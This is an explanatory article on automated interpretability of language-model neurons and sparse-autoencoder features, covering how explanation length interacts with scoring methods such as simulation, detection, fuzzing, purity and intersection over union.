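# Explanation length and scoring in the automatic explanation of neurons

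## What does an automated pipeline do when it explains a neuron?

Automated interpretability means using one AI model to describe the inner parts of another. The first parts described this way were neurons. A neuron is a single unit of a neural network that outputs one number, its activation, for any input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each of its neurons has an activation on every token, typically low on most and high on a few. An explanation is a phrase, sentence or logical formula that describes which inputs produce high activations. For example, GPT-4 wrote the explanation "days of the week" for a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) discusses this explanation.

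GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 such neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. Researchers used to inspect neurons by hand. OpenAI said it automated the work because nobody can do that for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions neurons in vision models that fire on inputs as different as poetry and dice. A neuron that corresponds to one concept is called monosemantic.

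Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around polysemanticity. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to reproduce a model's internal activations through a much wider hidden layer, in which nearly all units must stay at zero on any given token. Each hidden unit, called a feature, stands for a direction in the model's internal activity. In the autoencoders that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) explained in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fewer than 60 features were active at a time. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

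Features are often easier to describe than neurons, but a single feature can still mix several concepts. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), the autoencoders that do best on sparsity and reconstruction routinely learn such features. A pipeline explains features the same way it explains neurons, from texts and activation values, so it has the same trouble with multiple triggers.

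### The pipeline of 2023

The method in use today goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Automatic descriptions of neurons in vision models already existed. The OpenAI team did the same for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 in two roles: as the explainer, which writes the explanation, and as the scorer, which tests it. (The team's own word for the scorer was "simulator".)

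The pipeline starts by collecting texts. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which reused OpenAI's code, reports that OpenAI's team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the team then selected the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. *Automated Interpretability*, lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), instead gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) also gives five, which is probably the correct figure.

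Next the explainer reads the five excerpts, each presented as a column of tokens with a whole number from 0 to 10 beside each token. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which adopted this scale, explains that negative activations become 0 and the neuron's maximum becomes 10. A second column repeats only the tokens with nonzero values. The prompt, reprinted in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024), requests a summary "in a single sentence" and includes the instruction "Don't list examples of words." It ends with "the main thing the neuron does is to find:", and the explainer completes the line. In the reprinted example, the active tokens are "information" (2), "Internet" (4), "telecommunications" (4) and "networks" (6), and the completion is "Terminologies related to computer networks".

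The scorer now gets the explanation and some other texts without their activations, and has to predict the activation on each token. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses a prompt of the same type, which teaches the task with a toy example. The explanation is that the feature identifies vowels, the text is the letters a to f, and the correct activations are 10 for a and e and 0 for the other four letters.

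Finally, the pipeline computes the simulation score, which is the correlation between the scorer's predicted activations and the real ones. An explanation scores well if the predictions rise and fall where the real activations do. According to Huang and colleagues, each neuron's score is based on only ten excerpts, five that contain top activations and five drawn at random.

OpenAI reported that the "vast majority" of explanations scored poorly on this test. The company found over 1,000 neurons with an explanation that scored at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total. Lee and colleagues see two causes of low scores. Some neurons have no simple function to describe, and sometimes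 the method misses a function that is there. A low score alone is not enough to determine which cause applies.

The OpenAI team also tried explaining directions in a layer's activity instead of individual neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated. Atkinson and Feucht report that directions found this way in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. However, the procedure selects directions that are easy to explain, and their high scores do not show how much of the layer they account for.

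Current pipelines follow the same basic steps. They mostly explain features, and a typical autoencoder has 16,384 to 262,144 of them, according to *DECODE* (2026). The explainer often gets more than the top five texts. Paulo and colleagues gave theirs 40 examples of 32 tokens each, sampled from a wider range of activations, and put the cost of explanations at $200 per million features. Scoring has also become cheaper, because the scorer can answer yes or no instead of producing a number for every token. In detection it sorts whole texts into activating and non-activating, and in fuzzing it judges whether the right tokens are marked. The detection-style prompt in *DLM-Scope* (2026) still supplies a one-sentence explanation and asks only for the numbers of the matching texts. Many pipelines also revise their first draft. Bills and colleagues had already experimented with revising explanations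 against counterexamples, and *NeuronScope* (2026), for neurons, and *From Input to Output* (2026), for features, make repeated revision a central part of the method.

### Why the explanations were short, and what that costs

The first prompt already limited explanations to a single sentence, partly to spare the reader. Explanation was automated because people cannot work through hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a page of text on each would bring that problem back. The ban on listing words is probably meant to stop the explainer from copying out the limited number of strongly activating tokens in the five excerpts. A general description is riskier but more useful, because it also implies how the neuron will behave on texts the explainer never saw.

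OpenAI still listed the brevity of the explanations as one limitation of the work. It wrote that neurons "may have very complex behavior that is impossible to describe succinctly" and gave highly polysemantic neurons as an example.

Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL is hard to describe well in one short phrase. OpenAI had labelled it "possibly monosemantic". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that writes several descriptions per neuron or feature. For this neuron, it produced one about quantities and time periods, one about personal experiences or opinions, and one about indefinite articles before nouns. An explainer writing a single phrase can name the strongest trigger and leave out the rest. It can use a phrase vague enough to cover all three, but that phrase will also cover much text that doesn't activate the neuron. Or it can join the triggers with "or",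 which makes the phrase long. The wording of the 2023 prompt favours the first option, because it specifies the *main* thing the neuron finds.

An explanation can miss inputs that activate the neuron and cover inputs that don't, and both errors can be measured. Huang and colleagues treated an explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all the inputs it describes and no others. They sampled 300 explanations from the best-scoring group, those at 0.8 or higher. Of the inputs that matched an explanation, 64% activated the neuron (precision), and of the inputs that activated the neuron, 50% matched the explanation (recall). The "days of the week" neuron activated on a sentence containing "Wednesday" and on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday". A longer explanation might have fixed this by naming only certain days and adding whatever the Philadelphia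 sentence has in common with others like it. But part of the failure is unrelated to length, because a longer explanation can also wrongly include an input like "Thursday".

### Why a pipeline needs a reason to stop

If a phrase is too short to describe a neuron, the natural remedy is to add a clause for each example it misses. This can continue until the description lists every input that activates the neuron, at which point it is accurate but nobody learns anything from it.

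Bills and colleagues used a baseline close to this limit, a lookup table that holds a neuron's average activation for each token. The table predicts activations well for a neuron that depends only on the current token. As an explanation, it would have about 50,000 entries, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary.

Testing an explanation on new texts gives some protection against clauses that merely describe one excerpt the explainer saw, because such clauses rarely improve predictions on other excerpts and so rarely raise the score. But if a neuron has forty real triggers, an explanation can accurately list all forty, and each may improve the predictions a little. Testing on new texts doesn't show whether each of these additions is worth a reader's time.

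This is an example of a wider tension between faithfulness and complexity, described in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the properties that researchers want from explanations of machine-learning models. Simplifying an explanation makes it easier to understand, but too much simplification makes it unfaithful to the model. The survey describes a measure called "effective complexity", which addresses this by setting a minimum acceptable faithfulness and then looking for the least complex explanation that achieves it. A pipeline for neurons can do the same. It can also cap the length in advance, subtract from the score for each added word, or stop revising once the gains become small. It can't rely on an accuracy score that ignores length to decide how long an explanation should be.

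### Three ways of counting length

Any such rule needs a unit, and the literature uses several.

The length of a free-text explanation is usually measured in words or tokens. These are easy to count and track reading time, but they measure content only loosely, because a count doesn't distinguish extra wording from a change in meaning. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page collects explanations that various models wrote for autoencoder features with OpenAI's 2023 prompts. For one feature of the model Gemma-2B, GPT-4o-mini wrote "financial terms related to credit ratings". GPT-4o wrote "terms and phrases related to credit ratings and financial assessments by agencies", which is twice as long and adds almost nothing. For another feature of the same model, GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations", GPT-4-turbo used fifteen words for roughly the same idea, and GPT-4o-mini proposed something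 entirely different, economic agreements or negotiations.

When an explanation is a formula over a fixed list of concepts, as it often is in work on vision models, its length is the number of concepts in it. The logical formula "(water OR river) AND NOT boat" has length three. In a linear explanation, each concept has a weight, and the predicted activation is the weighted sum of how strongly the concepts are present in the image. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* treats an ordinary one-label explanation as the special case of length one. The researcher sets a maximum length before the search begins. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) concludes that when no formula within the limit describes a neuron well, a longer one would probably be necessary, even though it makes more work for the user.

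The third unit is the separate hypothesis. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* takes 1,000 strongly activating excerpts for each neuron or feature, sorts them into five clusters by similarity of meaning, and has a language model write a concise description of each cluster. *NeuronScope* splits broad explanations of a neuron into atomic parts, then groups those parts into distinct meanings. Each description can stay short while the explanation as a whole grows.

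The units of explanation length do not convert into one another. Three concepts joined by OR are three hypotheses, while three joined by AND are one narrower hypothesis. A sentence with two commas and an "or" may contain several hypotheses that a word count treats as one.

The number of hypotheses also affects the score, because the best of several can score well by luck. PRISM's developers measured how well a neuron's activation separated texts that fit a description from control texts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the average over the five descriptions was 0.65, and the best of the five averaged 0.85. When they repeated the test with descriptions taken at random from other neurons, the average fell to 0.52, but the best of five still scored 0.65, the same as the average for the real descriptions.

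## What does each score measure, and which errors does it miss?

A pipeline keeps extra words in an explanation only if they raise the score, so the choice of score determines which extra words can stay. Every score in common use compares what a neuron or feature did on some inputs with what the explanation implies it should have done. The scores differ in which texts they use, whether the scorer judges tokens or whole texts, and which statistic they report. None takes the explanation's length into account. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say they think shorter explanations are generally more useful.

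### What the scorer sees and returns

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the activations p that the scorer predicts from the explanation and the real activations a, over all tokens i:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. The result is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, 0 when the two are unrelated, and negative when they move in opposite directions. Scale does not affect the result, so a scorer that predicts every activation at half its true size still gets 1. Location does affect it, so a scorer that finds the right sentence but the wrong word in it gets a low score.

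Predicting a number for every token is expensive. With 100 texts per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues estimate a cost of $3,600 per 100,000 features, using a shortcut that gets all the predictions in one pass. The shortcut needs token probabilities that many commercial providers don't expose, and without it the estimate is $18,700. They estimate $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing.

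In detection, the scorer is given the explanation and five shuffled texts, and returns a 1 for each text it predicts will activate the feature and a 0 for each of the others. Detection accuracy is the fraction of texts labelled correctly. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones, so guessing gives 50%. An earlier version from EleutherAI, the open-source research group behind this pipeline, used 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts. A scorer that always returned 1 would be right on 71% of those texts, so EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups.

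Some papers, such as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), report detection and fuzzing scores as an AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen activating text higher than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5. If the scorer answers only yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy. It adds information only when the scorer gives a graded score, such as the probability it assigns to "yes".

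Fuzzing applies the yes-or-no question to tokens instead of whole texts. The scorer is given the explanation and a text with some tokens marked by double angle brackets. It returns 1 if every marked token fits the explanation and 0 if not. In EleutherAI's design, all 70 texts for a feature activated it. Fifty had the correct tokens marked. The other twenty had randomly chosen non-activating tokens marked, about as many as in a correctly marked text.

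Fuzzing is easier than simulation because the scorer judges tokens that are already marked. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B that their pipeline explained as URLs containing query parameters. The explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could pass the fuzzing test by telling marked links from marked non-links, but simulation required it to predict which parts of the URL the feature fired on, and the explanation didn't include that information.

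The embedding score uses a small encoder model (400 million parameters in Paulo and colleagues' case) to turn the explanation and each text into vectors, instead of asking a model a question. The cosine similarity between explanation and text is the prediction, and the score is the AUC of those similarities. At about $50 per 100,000 features, it is by far the cheapest score, but it measures whether a text is on the same topic as the explanation, so it fails for features without a topic. One feature fired on the word "plus" in sentences about construction costs, potato bread and comic books. Its explanation, which mentions logical operators and conjunctions, scored 0.73 in simulation and 0.43 in embedding, which is below chance.

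A fifth score, surprisal, measures whether the explanation helps a language model predict the text itself. For a text x and explanation z, the pipeline computes log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀), where z₀ is the dummy description "Various unrelated sentences." If the explanation is good, this difference should be larger for activating texts than for non-activating texts. The score is again an AUC.

### Purity, and why its "precision" means something else

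All five scores treat the explanation as a prediction and the activations as the truth. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, turn this round for the score they call purity. An evaluating model reads natural texts next to the explanation and rates each text 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The pipeline discards the texts rated 1, ranks the others by the real activation, and checks whether the texts rated 2 come out on top. The statistic is average precision:

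AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

Each j is an activation threshold, pⱼ is the share of texts above it that fit the explanation, and rⱼ is the share of all fitting texts that lie above it. A score near 1 means that strong activations occur only on the concept described. A polysemantic neuron scores low if its explanation describes only one of its triggers, because texts that contain the other triggers are rated 0 but rank high.

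Anyone comparing papers could confuse precision and recall here. An explanation's precision is usually the share of matching inputs that activate the neuron. The p in this formula is the share of activating inputs that match the explanation, which is usually called recall.

The *FADE* measures discard texts that receive the middle rating, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) follows the same rule when it applies them to its own explanations. If an added clause turns a text from a clear match into a partial one, the text drops out of the calculation and counts neither for nor against the clause. Careful wording probably matters most for these borderline texts.

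*FADE* has three more measures. Responsiveness uses the same rated texts as purity but measures only how well activations separate the two groups, computed as |2 × AUC − 1|, with 0 for no separation and 1 for perfect separation. Clarity uses the same statistic on different texts. The evaluating model writes new texts from the explanation, and the pipeline compares the activations on them with those on random natural texts. Faithfulness measures how the neuron or feature affects the model's output. The pipeline scales the activation up or down while the model writes, and measures how much more often the described concept appears than when the activation is set to zero.

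Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". Purity and responsiveness were high even though the description omits "under someone's". Clarity was low, because texts written from the description are mostly about belts.

### The word "stop"

EleutherAI explains precision and recall with a feature that fires on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers everything that activates the feature, so recall is high, but it also covers "stop the car", so precision is low. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Everything it covers activates the feature, so precision is high, but it misses every "won't stop", so recall is low.

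How much these errors lower the score depends on the texts in the test. Take a hypothetical test with 100 activating texts, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop", and 100 non-activating texts. Suppose the scorer applies each explanation without mistakes. In one version of the test, one non-activating text contains "stop" in some other context, and in the other version, 50 do.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision, 1 "stop" | Accuracy, 1 "stop" | Precision, 50 "stop" | Accuracy, 50 "stop" |
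|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 100% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 66.7% | 75% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the same feature, expanding "the word 'stop'" to the full explanation raises the score by half a point in the easy test and by 25 points in the hard one. A search that accepts a longer explanation only if it raises the score by at least one point would therefore keep the short one in the easy test.

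Adding "or 'won't'" to the narrow explanation widens it and gains 20 points in both versions, because the evidence for it is in the activating texts, which every test includes. Adding "after 'don't' or 'won't'" to the broad explanation restricts it, which can raise the score only if the non-activating texts include some that the restriction excludes. A pipeline with badly chosen non-activating texts will therefore favour lists of triggers over conditions on them, even when readers need the conditions more.

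Sampling non-activating texts at random makes the test fairly easy. According to Paulo and colleagues, most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so random non-activating texts cover many subjects and few contain the word the feature fires on. They conclude that such texts cannot show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a certain context. The remedy is to use hard negatives, which are non-activating examples that resemble the activating ones. EleutherAI tried taking these from texts that activate features with directions close to that of the feature under test, but its method did not properly handle texts on which both features fire.

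Simulation scoring can also favor the broad explanation. Suppose each of the 200 invented texts has 32 tokens, and every active "stop" has the same activation. The broad explanation, "the word 'stop'", then has a simulation score of 0.995 in the easy test and 0.81 in the hard one, while the narrow explanation scores 0.77 in both. The broad explanation therefore has the higher correlation even in the hard test, where the narrow one is five points more accurate. EleutherAI calls simulation "biased toward recall", and this example shows a mild bias of that kind even with hard negatives.

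EleutherAI's version of fuzzing is less able to detect a missing condition. It uses only texts that activate the neuron, so the only "stop" in a text is normally one on which the neuron fires. A scorer given only the explanation "the word 'stop'" will accept the correct marks, reject the random ones, and score 100%. Adding the condition about "don't" and "won't" therefore can't raise the score, however many texts the test includes.

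Purity falls between these cases. The broad explanation's purity drops from 0.995 in the easy test to 0.92 in the hard test, a fall of about 8 points, while its accuracy falls by 25. If "don't" and "won't" produce equally strong activations, the narrow explanation's purity is only about 0.6, because 40 of the 100 strongest texts don't fit it. A pipeline that optimised purity would add "or 'won't'" immediately but might never add the rest.

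Generation scoring catches explanations that are too broad but can miss ones that are too narrow. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts from each explanation and counted how many activated the feature. Many explanations produced texts that didn't, and one likely reason is that they left out context. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A model given the explanation "the word 'stop'" will eventually write about a bus stop, which doesn't activate the feature. But the explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" would get a perfect score, because every "don't stop" activates the feature and none of the texts test "won't stop".

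### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed the scores for the same 800 feature explanations, from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. These are their Spearman correlations, which compare only the rank order of the explanations:

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
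| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

The Pearson correlations are nearly the same (0.74 for detection with fuzzing and 0.46 for detection with simulation). Simulation and fuzzing both test explanations on tokens, and their scores agree fairly well. Detection, embedding and surprisal test them on whole texts, and their scores also agree with one another. Agreement between the two groups is weak, except that fuzzing agrees with detection almost as well as with simulation. With a correlation of 0.44 between simulation and detection, two explanations of one feature could easily swap ranks when the pipeline switches from one to the other.

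Agreement between scores also depends on which examples the explainer saw. In its 2024 experiments on GPT-2 features, EleutherAI found no correlation between detection and fuzzing scores for explanations written from randomly sampled examples. Looking at individual features, its researchers found that the scorer mostly handled correctly marked texts well but "utterly fails" on wrongly marked ones. They suspected that the task was too hard for the model. If so, part of the disagreement between scores comes from the scorer's limited ability, not the explanation.

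Fuzzing and detection scores can conflict, as they do for feature 2 in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, whose explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and continues "often in a formal or descriptive tone". The feature fires on "is" in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, "is" was marked, and the scorer accepted it as a linking verb. In detection, nothing was marked, so the scorer had to decide which sentences contained the right sort of linking verb. It rejected the sentences where the feature fires and accepted one about a neuroscientist. Paulo and colleagues say the explanation is specific about the token but vague about the context. The closing phrase about tone makes the explanation almost twice as long, but evidently didn't help the scorer find the right sentences.

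When an explanation scores high on one test and low on another, a researcher can use the difference to identify which part needs work. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the explanation omits the context or gets it wrong, and adding more words about the token won't fix that.

Human ratings agree most closely with fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted 700 texts, on a scale from "not related" to a full description of the active tokens. The ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, and just over 0.3 with embedding and surprisal. But the raters judged whether an explanation suited the text in front of them. The wording of the top grade implies that they saw activating texts, and in that case they would have rated "the word 'stop'" as highly as a fuzzing scorer does.

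Puri and colleagues compared simulation and purity scores for explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Choi and colleagues had produced the explanations in 2024 with an explainer trained on examples with high simulation scores. Many explanations with high simulation scores had low purity. The top tenth by simulation score were only slightly above average in clarity and responsiveness, and below average in purity.

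### An early audit of high-scoring explanations

In 2023, Huang and colleagues did the first thorough check of this kind, on GPT-2 XL neurons, and reported the 64% precision and 50% recall cited earlier. The study is dated, but its design is still instructive because the researchers looked for false positives where they were likely to occur.

For each of the 300 explanations, the researchers built two sets of sentences. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covered and put each in a sentence. Then they checked whether the neuron fired. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the explanation covered them. In a manual check, over 95% of the sentences were valid, and they removed bad and ambiguous ones.

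The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0, so the real ones contained information. Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, but all 300 explanations had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The study also counted any activation above zero as firing, while the simulation score depends mostly on strong activations. Recall may therefore be low partly because of weak activations that the explainer was never shown.

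Huang and colleagues use a short calculation to show how an explanation can score 0.8 or more and still make so many errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and the explanation says "year 2000 and 2001". Precision is 50% if the test gives both years equal weight. The error lowers the simulation score only if at least one of its five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction f of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − f)⁵, or about 5f when f is small. When f is 1%, the error doesn't lower the score 95% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to the explanation "the word 'stop'".

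The intervention test measured whether the model uses the neuron in the way the explanation suggests. For a neuron explained as "years", the researchers give the model "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The researchers built such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. For each concept, they ranked the neurons whose explanations named it by score, then swapped the activations of the top 1% and of increasingly large shares, up to all of them.

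Swapping those neurons changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen ones. Swapping number neurons changed them more often than that, but far less often than swapping neurons picked directly because their activations tracked the concept. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough to change the answers. These results are weak evidence against the wording of any particular explanation, because single neurons may have little influence however they are described. But they do show that a high simulation score isn't evidence of a causal role. Detection, fuzzing, embedding and purity scores aren't either, because they all compare texts with activations and don't measure effects on the model's output.

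Paulo and colleagues later developed an intervention score for features. A scorer reads text that the model wrote while the feature was artificially changed. The score is how much more probable the scorer rates the explanation given this text than given text written without the change. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on it. For example, one Gemma feature makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. Lengthening the description of its inputs would be the wrong fix, since a few words about its output already describe it.

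Huang and colleagues also found that many explanations are ambiguously worded. Many give a general term followed by a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods." The last two words may restrict the claim to periods or only give periods as an example, so a scorer has to guess whether the neuron should also fire on question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contained "related to", which is just as vague. Adding words like these can make it less clear which inputs an explanation covers, even though the explanation is longer.

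### Which statistics register a wrong explanation

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the last step of scoring, the statistic, separately from the other steps. They used neurons and other units whose correct concept they knew, along with labels marking which inputs contain that concept. Then they corrupted the labels in two ways. The missing labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks random other inputs as positive until the number of positives has doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A usable statistic should fall in both tests.

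To pass, a statistic had to fall by only 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of real units and more than 90% of simulated ideal ones. The real units came from eight settings in vision and language models. Five of the 18 statistics passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, intersection over union (the overlap between labelled and activating inputs divided by their union) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). The table gives the share of real units for which each statistic fell.

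| Statistic | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fails on extra labels |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fails on extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fails on extra labels |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails on extra labels |
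| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails on missing labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails both |

Spearman correlation also failed both tests. AUC with the roles of activation and label swapped, which *FADE* uses for clarity and responsiveness, failed on missing labels. Purity, which is average precision with the same roles swapped, passed on real units but narrowly failed on simulated ones because of the case where half of all inputs activate the unit.

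The failures occur because features rarely fire. If a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs, and an explanation covers those 100 plus another 100 by mistake, its precision is 50%. But the 100 mistakes are only 0.1% of the non-activating inputs, so balanced accuracy and AUC fall from 1 to 0.9995, too small a drop to count even by this lenient standard. F1 falls to 0.67 and the Pearson correlation to about 0.71. If the explanation instead misses half of the activating inputs, with no false positives, balanced accuracy falls to 0.75. Balanced accuracy therefore penalizes an explanation that is too narrow far more than one that is too broad, much as in the "stop" example with random negatives.

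The row on top and random inputs matters most for simulation scoring as pipelines practise it. The Pearson correlation passes when the inputs are sampled uniformly, but fails when half are the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and half are random, which is how Bills and colleagues chose their excerpts. Including so many strongly activating inputs makes the score behave like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores among high-scoring explanations.

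F1 would usually miss a broad explanation's errors on an ordinary detection sample, so the table should not be read as advice to compute it there. With 100 activating and 100 random non-activating texts, the explanation from the rarity example would cover an average of 0.1 non-activating texts per sample. Nine samples out of ten would contain no errors, and F1, accuracy and correlation would all be perfect. A balanced sample leaves out nearly all the inputs on which a broad explanation goes wrong. The choice of statistic can help only if the test includes those inputs, through a very large uniform sample or hard negatives.

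Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. They also used units with known concepts, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, to measure how reliably each statistic ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84) and F1 (0.81). AUC scored 0.77, accuracy 0.72 and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. One weakness of cosine similarity is that it depends strongly on the unit's average activation.

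These units are easier to explain than most because they were trained to detect one nameable thing. The two label tests also used ground-truth labels, so they leave out the errors a language model makes as scorer and the variation in its scores across samples of texts, which van der Ben and colleagues found to be large. The direction of the bias should still carry over to other units and to language-model scorers. When a pipeline scores with AUC, balanced accuracy or a top-and-random correlation, and draws its non-activating texts at random, an explanation can lose its restricting clauses with almost no drop in score.

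## What does added length buy when explanations are built from a fixed list of concepts?

When an explanation is a formula over a fixed list of concepts, both its length and its score can be exact. If people have already labelled the images with the concepts they show, a program can compute what the formula covers without a language model, and the score is the same every time. If adding a concept changes the score, the change comes from that concept and not from a scorer's mistakes. Researchers have mostly used this approach on single neurons in image classifiers, not on sparse autoencoder features.

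### Intersection over union and beam search

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, labels a neuron with the single concept that best matches where it fires. Mu and Andreas (2020) extended it to logical formulas in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They explained the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a small image classifier trained to recognise scenes. Each neuron produces a map of activations, one for each region of the image. Mu and Andreas stretched this map to the size of the image and counted the neuron as firing on the 0.5% of pixels with the highest activations across the dataset. Human labels mark which pixels show each of 1,105 concepts, such as objects, their parts, colours and whole scenes.

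The score is intersection over union (IoU). It is the number of pixels where the neuron fires and the formula holds, divided by the number where at least one of the two is true:

IoU = H / (A + F)

A is the number of pixels on which the neuron fires, H is the number of those pixels that the formula covers (hits), and F is the number of other pixels it covers (false positives). If a neuron fires on 1,000 pixels and the formula covers 300 of them and 500 others, the IoU is 300/1,500, or 0.2.

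There are far too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at each step:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every other concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, which gives about 33,000 new formulas. Score these and keep the ten best.
3. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length N.

N is the only limit on length. The search has no tolerance, so it accepts a concept that raises the IoU by any amount.

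IoU is H / (A + F), where H is the number of hits, A is the number of pixels on which the neuron fires, and F is the number of false positives. If OR adds a concept with h new hits and f new false positives, the score becomes (H + h) / (A + F + f), which is higher whenever h/f exceeds the current IoU. With one concept per neuron, the average IoU was 0.059. At that level, a new concept raises the score if the neuron fires on more than about 5.6% of the pixels the concept adds. That is eleven times the rate for pixels in general, but up to 94% of the added pixels can still be false positives. An AND NOT exclusion raises the score only if the neuron fires on less than 5.6% of the excluded pixels. The threshold rises with the score, reaching 9% at an IoU of 0.099, so it is harder for later concepts to improve the score.

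### What ten concepts say that one doesn't

The average IoU rose from 0.059 at N = 1 to 0.099 at N = 10, an increase of 68%. Mu and Andreas saw diminishing returns after that and used ten concepts for the rest of their analysis of this network.

Most of the gain comes from the first few added concepts. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of search on the same layer and reported an average IoU of 0.058 for one concept, 0.076 for two and 0.085 for three. Together with these results, the figure of 0.099 for ten concepts implies that the first two additions produce about two-thirds of the gain from all nine, while the other seven add an average of about 0.002 each.

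Part of the increase is automatic. A search that allows longer formulas can still return the shorter one, so the best score can't fall as N rises. Mu and Andreas also used the same images to search for formulas and to score them, so some of the later concepts may fit chance features of those images.

But the formulas do show information that a single label omits. Network Dissection labels neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula of length three scores 0.12, and the best of length ten scores 0.17. The length-ten formula lists bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, and excludes football fields and railings. A reader who saw only "bullring" would expect a very specialised neuron, but it fires on sports fields generally.

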